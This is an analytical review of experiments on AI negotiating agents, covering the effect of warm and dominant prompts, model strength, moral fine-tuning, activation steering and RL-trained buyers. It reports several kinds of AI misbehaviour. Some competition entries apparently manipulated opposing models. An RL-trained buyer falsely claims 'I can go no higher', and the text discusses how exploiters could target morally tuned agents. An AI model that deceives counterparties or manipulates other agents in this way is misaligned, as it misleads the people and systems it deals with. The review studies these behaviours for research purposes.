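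These scores measure the instructions in the prompt rather than the agent's behavior. The dominance score also mixes manner with substance, since advice on opening offers concerns the price itself. The warmth score is closer to measuring manner alone, but a prompt that emphasizes understanding the other side may well also lead an agent to concede more.

After each negotiation, the agents rated how satisfied they were with the outcome, the process, the relationship and the fairness of the deal. In a separate check on 228 cases, ratings by a model playing a human negotiator's role correlated moderately (0.58) with that person's own.

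### More deals on worse terms

The agents reached a deal in 75% of the table, 68% of the chair, 69% of the employment and 63% of the rental negotiations. Deal rates for individual agents in the final ranged from 39% to 87%, depending on the scenario. When a chair negotiation failed, the two sides lost $80 they could have shared.

Warm agents reached deals more often in all four scenarios. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated how much each outcome changed with each point of warmth or dominance. The table uses their estimates to show how outcomes differ for an agent with a warmth score of 80 compared with an equally dominant agent with a score of 20. The figures are approximate because the published estimates are rounded.

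| Negotiation | Warmer agent's own result, deals only | Warmer agent's own result, all negotiations | Its partner's result, all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | −$7.20 | +$7.20 | +$16.20 |
| Used chair | −$1.20 | +$3.60 | +$5.40 |
| Employment contract | −40 points | +134 points | +178 points |
| Rental contract | −107 points | +271 points | +390 points |

When warm agents closed a deal, they got somewhat worse terms, although the difference for the chair is too small to distinguish from zero. They still came out ahead over all negotiations because fewer of their negotiations failed. More frequent agreement, rather than better trades, also explains the extra value created. In the rental negotiations, the warmer agent and its partner together earned about 630 points more on average, but the deals that warm and cold agents signed did not reliably differ in total value.

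Satisfaction follows the same pattern. For the chair, 60 extra points of warmth raised the partner's average rating by about 0.3, from an overall mean of 4.96. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the rise was only about 0.01. The partners of warm agents were more satisfied almost entirely because they reached deals more often.

Dominance had the clearest effect in negotiations over the chair, where 60 extra points earned an agent $4.80 more per deal and $3.60 more over all negotiations, as much as the same increase in warmth did. In the employment negotiations, dominance led to slightly better terms but no reliable overall gain. It had no detectable effect on an agent's own earnings from the table or the rental contract.

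The last column of the table is the most relevant to exploitation. In all four scenarios, an agent's warmth benefited its partner more than it benefited the agent. For the chair, the additional deals brought in about $9 per negotiation, of which the warm agent kept $3.60. A user who cares only about their own money would still have chosen a warm agent in this competition, but would have gained even more from having a warm partner.

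### When extra deals make up for worse terms

An agent's average result is the share of negotiations it closes multiplied by its average earnings per deal. Suppose a firm seller closes 60% of chair sales at an average price of $84, which is $44 above the store's offer. It earns an average of $26.40 per negotiation. A warm seller closes 75% at an average of $78 and earns 0.75 × $38, or $28.50. Because the warm seller closes a quarter more deals, it would still match the firm seller at an average price of $75.20, where it earns a fifth less per deal.

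In general, with *p* for the share of negotiations closed and *v* for the average gain per deal, the warm agent does better when

*p*(warm) / *p*(firm) > *v*(firm) / *v*(warm).

Both ratios depend on the partners, as three invented groups of buyers show:

| Buyers | Firm seller | Warm seller | Firm seller's average | Warm seller's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | closes 60% at $84 | closes 75% at $78 | $26.40 | $28.50 |
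| Rarely walk away | closes 90% at $84 | closes 95% at $78 | $39.60 | $36.10 |
| Hard bargainers | closes 40% at $80 | closes 95% at $55 | $16.00 | $14.25 |

When buyers rarely walk away, a seller can gain few extra deals by being warm. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the competition, similarly says in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however coldly the other behaves. With hard bargainers, the warm seller closes nearly every deal, but on terms so bad that the extra deals do not make up for them.

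The competition's results are averages over the partners that entrants created. Vaccaro and colleagues checked whether the partner's warmth and dominance changed their estimates and found that they did not. But they did not estimate whether warmth helps an agent less against a dominant partner than against a mild one. A developer would need that comparison to know whether a friendly agent is safe with an exploitative partner, and the published transcripts should make it possible.

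Warm agents may also have got worse terms without conceding more. They closed some deals that colder agents would have lost, probably with difficult partners who offered poor terms. Such deals would lower their average price even if they conceded no more to any given partner than a cold agent would. A fairer comparison would use only partners with whom both kinds of agent reached a deal.

Another problem is that warmth was not assigned at random, so entrants who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better ones. The full prompt for one agent, called Loser, which scored 0 on both scales, was "Be the worst negotiator possible". As a seller it asked $200 for the chair, repeated the figure and lost the sale. Entries like this make coldness look worse than it is. Warmth and dominance together accounted for 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned from one negotiation to the next,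 so most of that variation had other causes. The overall winner succeeded because of a long private analysis before it made any offer. Some other entries did well by manipulating the opposing model instead of bargaining with it.

After the 157 entrants who took part in both rounds saw their first results, their prompts became, on average, less warm and more dominant.

### Two equally warm sellers

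Individual transcripts show how widely manner and substance can differ. An agent called Mr. Nice Guy, which scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, was selling the chair and opened at $100. The buyer mentioned the store's price of $120 and asked for something "closer to that". Taken literally, this was a request to pay more, but Mr. Nice Guy thanked the buyer and dropped to $90. The buyer then offered $80 and held to it. Mr. Nice Guy went down to $85 and finally accepted $80 "as a gesture of goodwill". That price gave it half the surplus, whereas its opening price would have given it three quarters.

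Therapist 2.0 also scored 95 for warmth, but 85 for dominance. Its prompt told it to build rapport above all, to use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value", and to start with an extreme offer. It opened at $150 and asked what the buyer was looking for in a chair. It then sympathised with the buyer's tight budget and lowered its price to $135, $130, $128 and finally $126 with a small cushion included. The buyer accepted, although the store sold a similar chair for $120. Therapist 2.0 gained $86, which was more than the negotiation's entire surplus of $80.

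Therapist 2.0 also conceded, by $24 in total compared with Mr. Nice Guy's $20, but the two sellers started and stopped at different prices. They faced different buyers, and one transcript each proves little. However, MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that Therapist 2.0 did well across the competition at both reaching deals and claiming value.

The same article contrasts it with The Art of the Deal, an agent whose prompt demanded ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim any value. In one published transcript it opened at $150, as Therapist 2.0 did, and mocked the buyer's offers. It rejected even an offer of $125, which was more than the store's price. It came down only to $140, and the buyer left.

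The price is enough to explain the failed deal, even without the insults, because no buyer should pay $140 for a chair that costs $120 elsewhere. Therapist 2.0 kept lowering its price and The Art of the Deal did not, so the two agents differed in their offers as well as their tone. A clean test would give two agents the same schedule of offers and vary only the wording. Liu came close to this by testing false urgency and claimed authority, and found no effect, but those tests varied pressure, and friendliness may work differently.

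Each of these negotiations was also a one-off. Agents could not remember whether a partner had been generous or exploitative, so the competition cannot show whether partners bargain harder against an agent known to be soft.

### Project Deal

The second large test used real belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company set up in December 2025 for 69 of its employees, who each received $100 to spend. Claude, the company's model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers went into their agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

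Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People later carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus runs, exchanging the goods as their agents had agreed. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

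For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a seller using Haiku, a weaker model, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each difference is about a fifth of a typical sale. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. In one of the largest gaps, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

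Random assignment makes this good evidence that the model mattered, since each person's instructions stayed the same when the model changed. The price estimates are a little less reliable than random assignment would normally make them, because they cover only completed sales. Opus may have been better at finding generous partners as well as at bargaining with them.

Participants gave little sign of noticing a difference between the models. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their bundles of purchases and sales without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The measure may partly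 explain this result, since someone who likes the lamp their agent bought is unlikely to rank the bundle lower because it cost $2 more.

Some participants asked for a friendly agent, and one said he didn't want his coworkers to think of him as a haggler. Others wanted their agents to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for an aggressive agent, then compared their results with everyone else's.

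Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the asking prices, the difference fell to about $1, which could also be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, but chance could explain that difference too.

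The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent wiped away tears while bargaining for a bicycle. Its bargaining, however, was ordinary. When offered the bike for $75, it proposed $55 and settled at $65, the midpoint. It had also disclosed in its first message that it could spend up to $100.

### What a null result among colleagues can show

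Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. The estimates do point that way, but the test of instructions was much weaker than the test of models. The p-values that Anthropic published imply the following approximate 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that the data do not rule out:

- An aggressive seller's chance of selling an item could be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 18 points higher.
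- An aggressive buyer could pay anywhere from $3.30 less to $4.50 more.

The second range includes a saving of $2.45, the amount buyers gained by having Opus instead of Haiku. So the data do not rule out that telling an agent to buy aggressively helps as much as giving it the stronger model.

The test of instructions is weaker than the test of models for two reasons. First, many participants had different models in different markets, so Anthropic could compare the same person and item under both models, but each person's instructions were identical in all four markets. Running the market four times therefore produced more deals without adding any aggressive people to the sample. Second, people chose their own instructions. Those who asked for aggression may have owned more valuable goods or cared more about money, which could either hide an effect of the instructions or create a false one.

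The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings with money from their employer, through agents that were all versions of Claude. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. In such a market, a friendly agent runs little risk of being exploited, and an aggressive agent's partners have no particular reason to walk away. The null result is some evidence that people can ask for a friendly agent without getting much worse deals when they trade with people like themselves. It provides no evidence about how a friendly agent would fare against a company's sales agent tuned to extract as much as possible, and neither would a larger sample of the same kind of people.

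Anthropic also acknowledges that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform. The MIT competition's results also suggest this. It had far more negotiations, and its entrants wrote detailed prompts solely to win, whereas Project Deal's participants mentioned their preferred style in an interview of under ten minutes. A passing request for toughness may affect an agent less than a page of instructions about opening offers and counter-offers.

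### Weaker models or softer ones

Haiku's losses leave it unclear whether a weaker model earns less because it gives in too readily or because it is worse at bargaining in general. *The Automated but Risky Game*, which bears on this question, gave nine models the same instructions, to sell for as much profit or buy at as large a discount as possible. It had every model negotiate with every other over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's budget varied from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price.

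To put a figure on unequal matches, the study took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 cases in which all the pairings it examined had reached a deal:

| Weaker model | Change in price when it buys from DeepSeek-R1 | Change in price when it sells to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1% | −14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.1% | −7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1% | −6.9% |

The baseline is DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with a copy of itself. These percentages refer to the price, so a seller's profit falls by a much larger percentage. A merchant who buys an item for $80 and normally sells it for $100 loses 70% of the profit if the selling price drops by 14%. The averages are in dollars, so houses affect them most, and the comparison excludes failed negotiations.

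As a seller, GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same large discount to everyone. Its average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across all nine buyers, while the discount it got as a buyer varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller. If the buyers' skill were responsible for its losses as a seller, stronger buyers should have got much larger discounts than weaker ones. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, describes such losses as stronger agents exploiting weaker ones, but this is only partly right for GPT-3.5 as a seller. It gave discounts as an unconditionally soft agent would, and such an agent loses money even to unskilled buyers.

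Other results point to weak capability. Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller of the two Qwen models in the main comparison, broke its limits most often. Its rates were 11.8% for buying over budget and 7.9% for selling below cost, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. But as a buyer it was also especially prone to keep haggling after the seller had stated its minimum price, which eagerness to agree would not explain. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have had trouble recognising when to accept and when to leave, and both mistakes cost it money. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models also got better prices as both buyers and sellers, although size could change a model's readiness to concede as well as its skill.

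How softly a single model bargains can also vary with its budget. Buyers with budgets at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's offer as soon as they could afford it, despite the instruction to get the lowest price. Average discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap arises because a buyer with too little money can only buy at a large discount. But some buyers with ample budgets paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they had. The stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3, never did this.

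None of these tests fully separates the two explanations. That would take an experiment that randomly assigns both the model and the instructions, so that a strong model told to be soft and a weak model told to be firm face the same partners. Until someone runs one, a poor result for a friendly small model is not good evidence against friendliness.

The sellers in this study also suggest that the lesson from the MIT competition does not apply equally to every model. GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models closed many deals, but at such thin margins that most of the other models earned nearly ten times GPT-3.5's total profit, a gap that more deals could not have closed. GPT-4o-mini had the highest margin per sale but completed few sales, and *LLM Rationalis?* also found it a rigid seller. Every agent in the MIT competition used GPT-4o-mini, so warm instructions may have helped there because the model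 was losing deals by refusing to concede. The same instructions would help much less with a model that already agrees too easily.

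## Models fine-tuned to be moral or altruistic

An agent follows an instruction to be friendly only while the instruction is in its prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the agent brings the same disposition to every partner, including exploitative ones. Whether it can still defend itself depends on what the training rewarded.

### A rule against betrayal and a reward for total welfare

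In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They used the conventional payoffs, except that a lone defector got 4 points instead of 5. Each round, the model received the payoffs and both players' previous moves, then chose between two actions neutrally labelled "action1" and "action2".

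Reinforcement learning would normally score each choice by the points it earned. Tennant and colleagues also used intrinsic rewards, formulas they wrote to express moral values. Their deontological reward, named after duty-based theories of ethics, is −3 if the agent defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round and 0 otherwise. Their utilitarian reward is total welfare, the agent's points plus the partner's. A fourth reward combines the agent's own points with the deontological reward.

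The table shows what each reward gives for a single move, assuming that the partner repeats its previous move.

| Reward | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Own points and rule | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the welfare reward, cooperating is worth 2 points more than defecting, whatever the partner does. If an agent cooperates for ten rounds with a partner who always defects, the agent earns nothing and the partner earns 40. If the agent had retaliated from the second round on, it would have earned 9 and the partner 13, for a total of 22 instead of 40, so the welfare reward favors being exploited over retaliating.

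A far-sighted welfare agent could still have reason to retaliate against a partner who responds to punishment. One round of retaliation lowers the players' combined points from 4 to 2, while each round of restored cooperation raises them from 4 to 6, so retaliation is worthwhile if it restores cooperation for more than one round. But this training probably did not teach the model to look ahead, probably because the reward for each move counted only that round. The agent trained on its own points learned to defect almost always against tit-for-tat, which earned it 1 point per round when steady cooperation would have earned 3.

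The rule treats a persistent defector differently. After a defection it gives 0 for either response, so it permits retaliation without teaching it. How exploitable the agent becomes depends on something the reward leaves open, namely how often it forgives. Suppose it always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates with probability *q* after a defection. In a long game, a partner who always defects earns an average of

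4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*

points per round, while a partner who always cooperates earns 3. Defecting pays only if the agent forgives more than two thirds of defections.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) cites this line of work for the claim that ethical constraints may make models easier to exploit. The payoffs support that claim for the welfare reward, but for the rule it holds only if the agent is very forgiving.

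### What the small model learned

The main training partners were tit-for-tat and a second language model that was learning at the same time. Tennant and colleagues also separately trained agents against partners that played randomly, always defected or always cooperated. They then tested the agents trained with tit-for-tat against a random partner, using new action labels.

In the test, the rule-trained agent almost never defected against a cooperator and usually defected after its partner defected. If it also forgave fewer than half of other partners' defections, a persistent defector would earn less than 2.5 points per round and would do better by cooperating. During training, however, the same kind of agent had come to prefer cooperation in general, although the rule did not reward this. The welfare-trained agent essentially always cooperated in the test, regardless of its partner's last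 move. A persistent defector could earn 4 points per round against it, while the agent would earn nothing.

The model was prompted for the action that would achieve "the highest possible score in points", even when the reward was moral. The welfare-trained agent cooperated with defectors anyway. In the experiments of Huynh and colleagues, one sentence about caring only for one's own payoff stopped most of the pointless giving by two untuned models. A trained disposition may be harder to switch off with an instruction, although a 2-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about larger ones.

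The test also included four other two-action games with different payoffs. The rule-trained agent still followed its rule in all four. The welfare-trained agent kept cooperating even in a game where mutual "defection" gives each player 4 points and mutual "cooperation" gives each 1. Mutual defection would have served its training goal better, with a total of 8 points instead of 2, so the agent had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise welfare.

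Some of the apparent morality may have been a preference for a label or a position in the payoff table, which would make an agent unsafe with any partner. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the selfish agent looked moral and the moral agents looked worse. Reversing both the table's rows and its columns, with the new labels, also made the selfish agent look more cooperative than the moral ones. But a fixed preference cannot explain all of the rule-trained agent's behaviour, since its choice varied with the partner's last move.

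*MoralReason* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the moral disposition generalises. Tennant and colleagues did test a version without payoffs, in which two flatmates decide whether to clean, and the agents' choices moved closer to random. More recently, *Pedagogical Games* found that training on numerical games alone can reduce harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35%. This happened only with repeated public goods games, in which a group shares what its members contribute, and not with two-player reciprocity games, the kind Tennant and colleagues used.

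A developer also needs different information for each of the two moral rewards. The rule requires only a record of the partner's last move, while the welfare reward requires both sides' payoffs. Those payoffs are hard to obtain in real bargaining because a seller rarely reveals the lowest price it would accept.

### GPT-4o before tuning

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, worked with a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their main game is a one-shot sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. The model stated in advance what it would do as first mover, and what it would do as second mover if the other player cooperated or defected. Comparing its last two answers shows whether it treats cooperators and defectors differently.

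With the instructions from an earlier experiment on humans, untuned GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time after both defection and cooperation. With a refined version of those instructions, it cooperated after 2% of defections, compared with 6% for the human participants. The untuned model therefore either cooperated almost unconditionally or reciprocated nearly perfectly, depending on how the researchers worded the rules. The smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, which the researchers did not tune either, almost never cooperated in this game.

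Prompting GPT-4o to be selfish did not work well. With the refined prompt to be purely self-interested, the model still cooperated after every cooperative move, and its cooperation rate after defections rose from 2% to 34%.

Backmann and colleagues found that a moral setting can also change how much a model's cooperation depends on its partner's behavior. They tested nine models in repeated social dilemmas with a partner that always cooperated or always defected. Some versions were neutral, while others involved a moral issue, such as whether to report earnings honestly to a business partner. GPT-4o cooperated 20% of the time in the neutral versions and 68% in the moral ones, but it matched its partner's previous move less often, 58% of the time compared with 65%. A player who ignores the partner would match 50% of the time, so these figures imply that the gap between GPT-4o's cooperation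 with cooperators and with defectors shrank from about 29 percentage points to 16. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation also rose, from 34% to 56%, but its gap stayed at about 52 points, so a model that becomes more cooperative does not always become less selective.

### Training GPT-4o on worked examples

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to be self-interested and another to be moral, with 400 examples each. Every example was a sequential prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, followed by step-by-step reasoning and the best strategy according to a formula. For the self-interested agent, the formula is its own expected payoff. For the moral agent, it is

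½ × (own expected payoff) + ½ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy).

The second half expresses the idea, associated with Immanuel Kant, that people should act as they would want everyone to act. To calculate the expected payoffs, the researchers assumed that other players cooperate as often as humans did in the earlier experiment.

Under this moral formula, retaliation can be the best choice. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 65, mutual defection pays each 25, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 80 and the other gets 20. If two copies of a player both cooperate when moving first, neither ever has to respond to a defection, so the moral half of the formula is the same however they would respond. The choice of response then depends only on the selfish half, which is higher for defecting (25) than for cooperating (20).

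The results below, except those in the last column, are averages over six sets of payoffs. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who then returns part of the increased amount or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. If the other player rejects it, each gets 10 points.

| Player | Cooperates as first mover | After cooperation | After defection | Returns money in trust game | Accepts 15 of 100 |
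|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30% | 31% | 6% | 33% | 81% |
| Untuned, original instructions | 95% | 95% | 95% | 97% | 54% |
| Untuned, refined instructions | 97% | 98% | 2% | 95% | 54% |
| Self-interested agent | 100% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 0% |
| Moral agent | 98% | 89% | 6% | 88% | 2% |

The moral agent distinguished well between cooperators and defectors, but so did the untuned model with the refined instructions. The main results for the tuned agents also use the refined instructions, so they do not show whether tuning would correct the model's tendency to reward defection under the original instructions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the self-interested agent changed the most and stopped reciprocating cooperation altogether.

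The moral agent also behaved very differently in one game than its average suggests. That game pays 45 each for mutual cooperation and 15 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 10. Two copies of the agent therefore earn more in total when one exploits the other (100) than when both cooperate (90). Under the assumptions used in training, the formula narrowly favours the strange plan of defecting first, defecting after cooperation and cooperating after defection. The moral agent cooperated after 38% of defections and only 32% of cooperative moves. A variant without the identity cues used in fine-tuning followed the plan almost perfectly and cooperated after every defection. A partner who knew the formula could look for games with payoffs like these.

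Training on the prisoner's dilemma also changed behaviour in the other two games, though not always as the formulas predict. A purely selfish player should keep everything in the trust game and accept 15 points over 10 in the ultimatum game. The self-interested agent returned money 55% of the time and never accepted the 15 points. The moral agent refused very unequal splits, which looks like a useful defence against lowball offers, although according to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian player would accept any offer. The defence was also fragile, since without the identity cues the moral agent accepted the 15 points 78% of the time. This result is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' claim that the cues had limited impact.

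Even reliable retaliation cannot protect a first mover in a game played once. In the game with payoffs of 65, 25, 80 and 20, the moral agent's usual strategy earns 65 against a copy of itself. If it moves first against the self-interested agent, it cooperates and the other defects, so it gets 20 and the other gets 80. If the self-interested agent moves first, both cooperate and get 65. Averaged over the two roles, the moral agent earns 42.5 and the self-interested agent 72.5. Lu and colleagues did not run this pairing, but these results follow from the strategies the agents stated.

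Lu and colleagues paired a self-interested agent with a moral agent in a repeated pricing game, where the two sold competing products for 300 rounds. Under a prompt that emphasised long-run profit, the self-interested agent charged an average of 1.66 over the last 20 rounds and the moral agent 1.68, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. The demand formula implies that, at those average prices, the self-interested agent earned about 7% more per round than the moral agent. The moral agent tended to settle on a price and keep it, which Lu and colleagues believe helped its rival. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were only a few runs.

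Cooperation between sellers also harms their customers. When paired with copies of itself, untuned GPT-4o charged 1.84, close to the monopoly price of 1.93, while the moral agent charged 1.64. In a later article, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu describe untuned assistants as "nice but naïve" and acknowledge that much work remains to test whether trained dispositions carry over to new settings.

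### Adding altruism to a model's internal activity

Developers can also change a model's disposition while it is running, without retraining it. Sun and Zhang (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Persona Vectors in Games*. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait such as altruism.

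To find the direction, Sun and Zhang collected the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, using five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how altruistic each answer was, and they kept only the pairs that differed as intended. They averaged the activations over each answer, subtracted the selfish answer's average from the altruistic one's, and averaged these differences across all the pairs. When the model later played a game, they changed the activations at layer 20 of 28 according to

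new activations = old activations + *β* × persona vector.

A positive *β* pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative *β* pushes it away. When *β* was large in either direction, the answers became less coherent and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

In the dictator game, the model divides 100 dollars with someone who has no say. It gave away 15 dollars on average without steering and 55 with *β* at 3. Altruism steering also made it cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma and offer more in the ultimatum game. Steering away from altruism was much less reliable. Offers rose again when *β* went below −2, so a developer could not count on a negative value to make a conciliatory agent bargain harder.

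In a game about reparations, the model had cost the other player 100 dollars and had to decide how much to pay back. As *β* increased from 0 to 5, the altruism rating of its written answers tripled, but the amount it paid rose by only 50%.

The model's words and choices differed more with a second vector, for forgiveness. Sun and Zhang told the model about a partner's past behaviour, such as keeping all the money in an earlier trust game. Steering towards forgiveness made the answers sound more forgiving in every game, but it made the choices less forgiving in the trust games, in a game about paying to punish a cheat, and in one about choosing a partner. In the trust games, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence and then sent only around 30 dollars as a cautious first step. Without steering, it was more likely to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and focus on what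 it could gain by investing.

Steering towards forgiveness may have made the agent harder to exploit in this case, because it sent less money to a known cheat. A tester who read only the explanations would conclude the opposite. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings were misleading in the same way, since it scored the cautious answers as highly forgiving. As with the warm sellers in the MIT competition, the money an agent sends or the price it accepts shows whether it concedes.

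Sun and Zhang also found a partly separate direction for what the model expects of others. Steering along it changed the model's predictions of other players' generosity more than steering the model's own altruism did. It may therefore be possible to make an agent that is generous but expects little from strangers, though they did not test whether such an agent would bargain better.

### No opponent trained to exploit them

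None of the three fine-tuning and steering studies trained an opponent against a frozen agent, so none of them measured exploitability. Tennant and colleagues tested their agents with a random partner, which cannot adapt. Their second learning model adapted only during training, while the agent was also changing. Of these tests, only Lu and colleagues' pricing game set two separately tuned agents against each other, and neither was learning to exploit the other. Sun and Zhang's partners existed only as descriptions in a prompt, and each game ended after one decision.

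The payoffs suggest that a learned exploiter would do best by defecting against the welfare-trained agent. It would benefit from defecting against the rule-trained agent only if that agent forgave much more often than it did with the random partner. The moral version of GPT-4o is harder to predict, because its response to a defection changed with the payoffs and with small changes in its training prompts. An opponent could discover those weak points by trial and error, without any knowledge of moral philosophy.

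## Bargainers trained for their own profit

A developer who worries about exploitation can do the opposite of moral training and reward an agent only for what it earns itself. Three 2026 studies did this with Qwen models of different sizes. An agent trained this way has no reason to be generous, but it still benefits from reaching agreement, because a failed negotiation earns it nothing.

### A buyer rewarded for its share of the surplus

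*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters. The researchers call its reward verifiable because a program can calculate it from the final price, so no other model has to judge the conversation. With *B* for the buyer's budget, *C* for the seller's cost and *P* for the agreed price, a deal earns

reward = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|.

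If the budget exceeds the seller's cost, the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus, from 0 when it pays its whole budget to 1 when it pays only the cost. For some products the cost exceeds the budget, so any deal earns a negative reward and the buyer should walk away. A negotiation that ends without a deal earns 0, and a buyer that offers more than its budget or breaks the required format gets −1.

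The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, instructed to sell for as much as possible. Software blocked any sale below cost, because the buyer could otherwise have learned to profit from the seller's mistakes. The two had six rounds to agree on a price for a product from Amazon. The researchers reserved 128 of the 930 products for testing. Training took 60 steps of 512 negotiations each, or about 31,000 in all.

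The buyer first learned to open with much lower offers. Between steps 12 and 20, its offers were so low that sellers often refused to deal, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and the deal rate recovered. After about step 30 it lowered them again, but the deal rate stayed near 90%.

One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, so the surplus was $32.76. The untrained buyer opened at $50, announced that $56 was its maximum and paid that. The trained buyer opened at $10, went up to $25 and bought the cologne for $30, which gave it 79% of the surplus. Its last message claimed "I can go no higher", although it had another $26 to spend. The reward depends only on the price, so it doesn't penalize bluffing.

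The researchers attribute the late improvement to growing skill at persuasion. But they did not test the buyer without its messages, so better-chosen offers may explain just as much of the improvement.

### Stronger and more hostile sellers

The buyer then faced four held-out partners. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a high level of reasoning. The other three were the Qwen seller with an added persona: a begging seller that pleads for a better price, an insulting one that uses threats and abuse, and an unyielding one that refuses almost every offer. Each cell below gives the average reward and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

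| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model untrained | GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral Qwen | 0.77, 92% | 0.01, 73% | 0.40, 92% | 0.34, 91% | 0.32, 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41, 75% | −0.27, 61% | 0.18, 91% | 0.11, 91% | 0.12, 93% |
| Begging Qwen | 0.70, 77% | −0.02, 59% | 0.38, 89% | 0.29, 83% | 0.28, 83% |
| Insulting Qwen | 0.50, 73% | −0.16, 35% | 0.23, 64% | 0.07, 63% | 0.07, 58% |
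| Unyielding Qwen | 0.12, 40% | −0.37, 1% | 0.03, 7% | −0.07, 8% | −0.02, 4% |

GPT-5.4, Kimi and DeepSeek all used step-by-step reasoning. The paper reports two different sets of results for GPT-5.4 with the insulting and unyielding sellers. The table uses the more detailed set, in which GPT-5.4 scores higher. In the other set, it scores 0.13 and 0.00. The untrained model's negative rewards come largely from offers above its own budget, a mistake that training almost eliminated.

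Dividing the reward by the deal rate gives the buyer's approximate share of the surplus in each deal. Subtracting the reward from the deal rate gives roughly what the seller earned on average, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Seller | Trained buyer's share per deal | GPT-5.4's share per deal | Seller's average gain from the trained buyer | Seller's average gain from GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
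| Neutral Qwen | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Begging Qwen | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Insulting Qwen | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Unyielding Qwen | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer gained more than twice as much per deal as GPT-5.4 did as a buyer, but it closed only 75% of the possible deals, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. If it had closed 91% at the same prices, its reward would have been 0.50 instead of 0.41. The buyer's larger gain per deal still more than made up for the lost deals, but the buyer and seller together gained less because they closed fewer deals.

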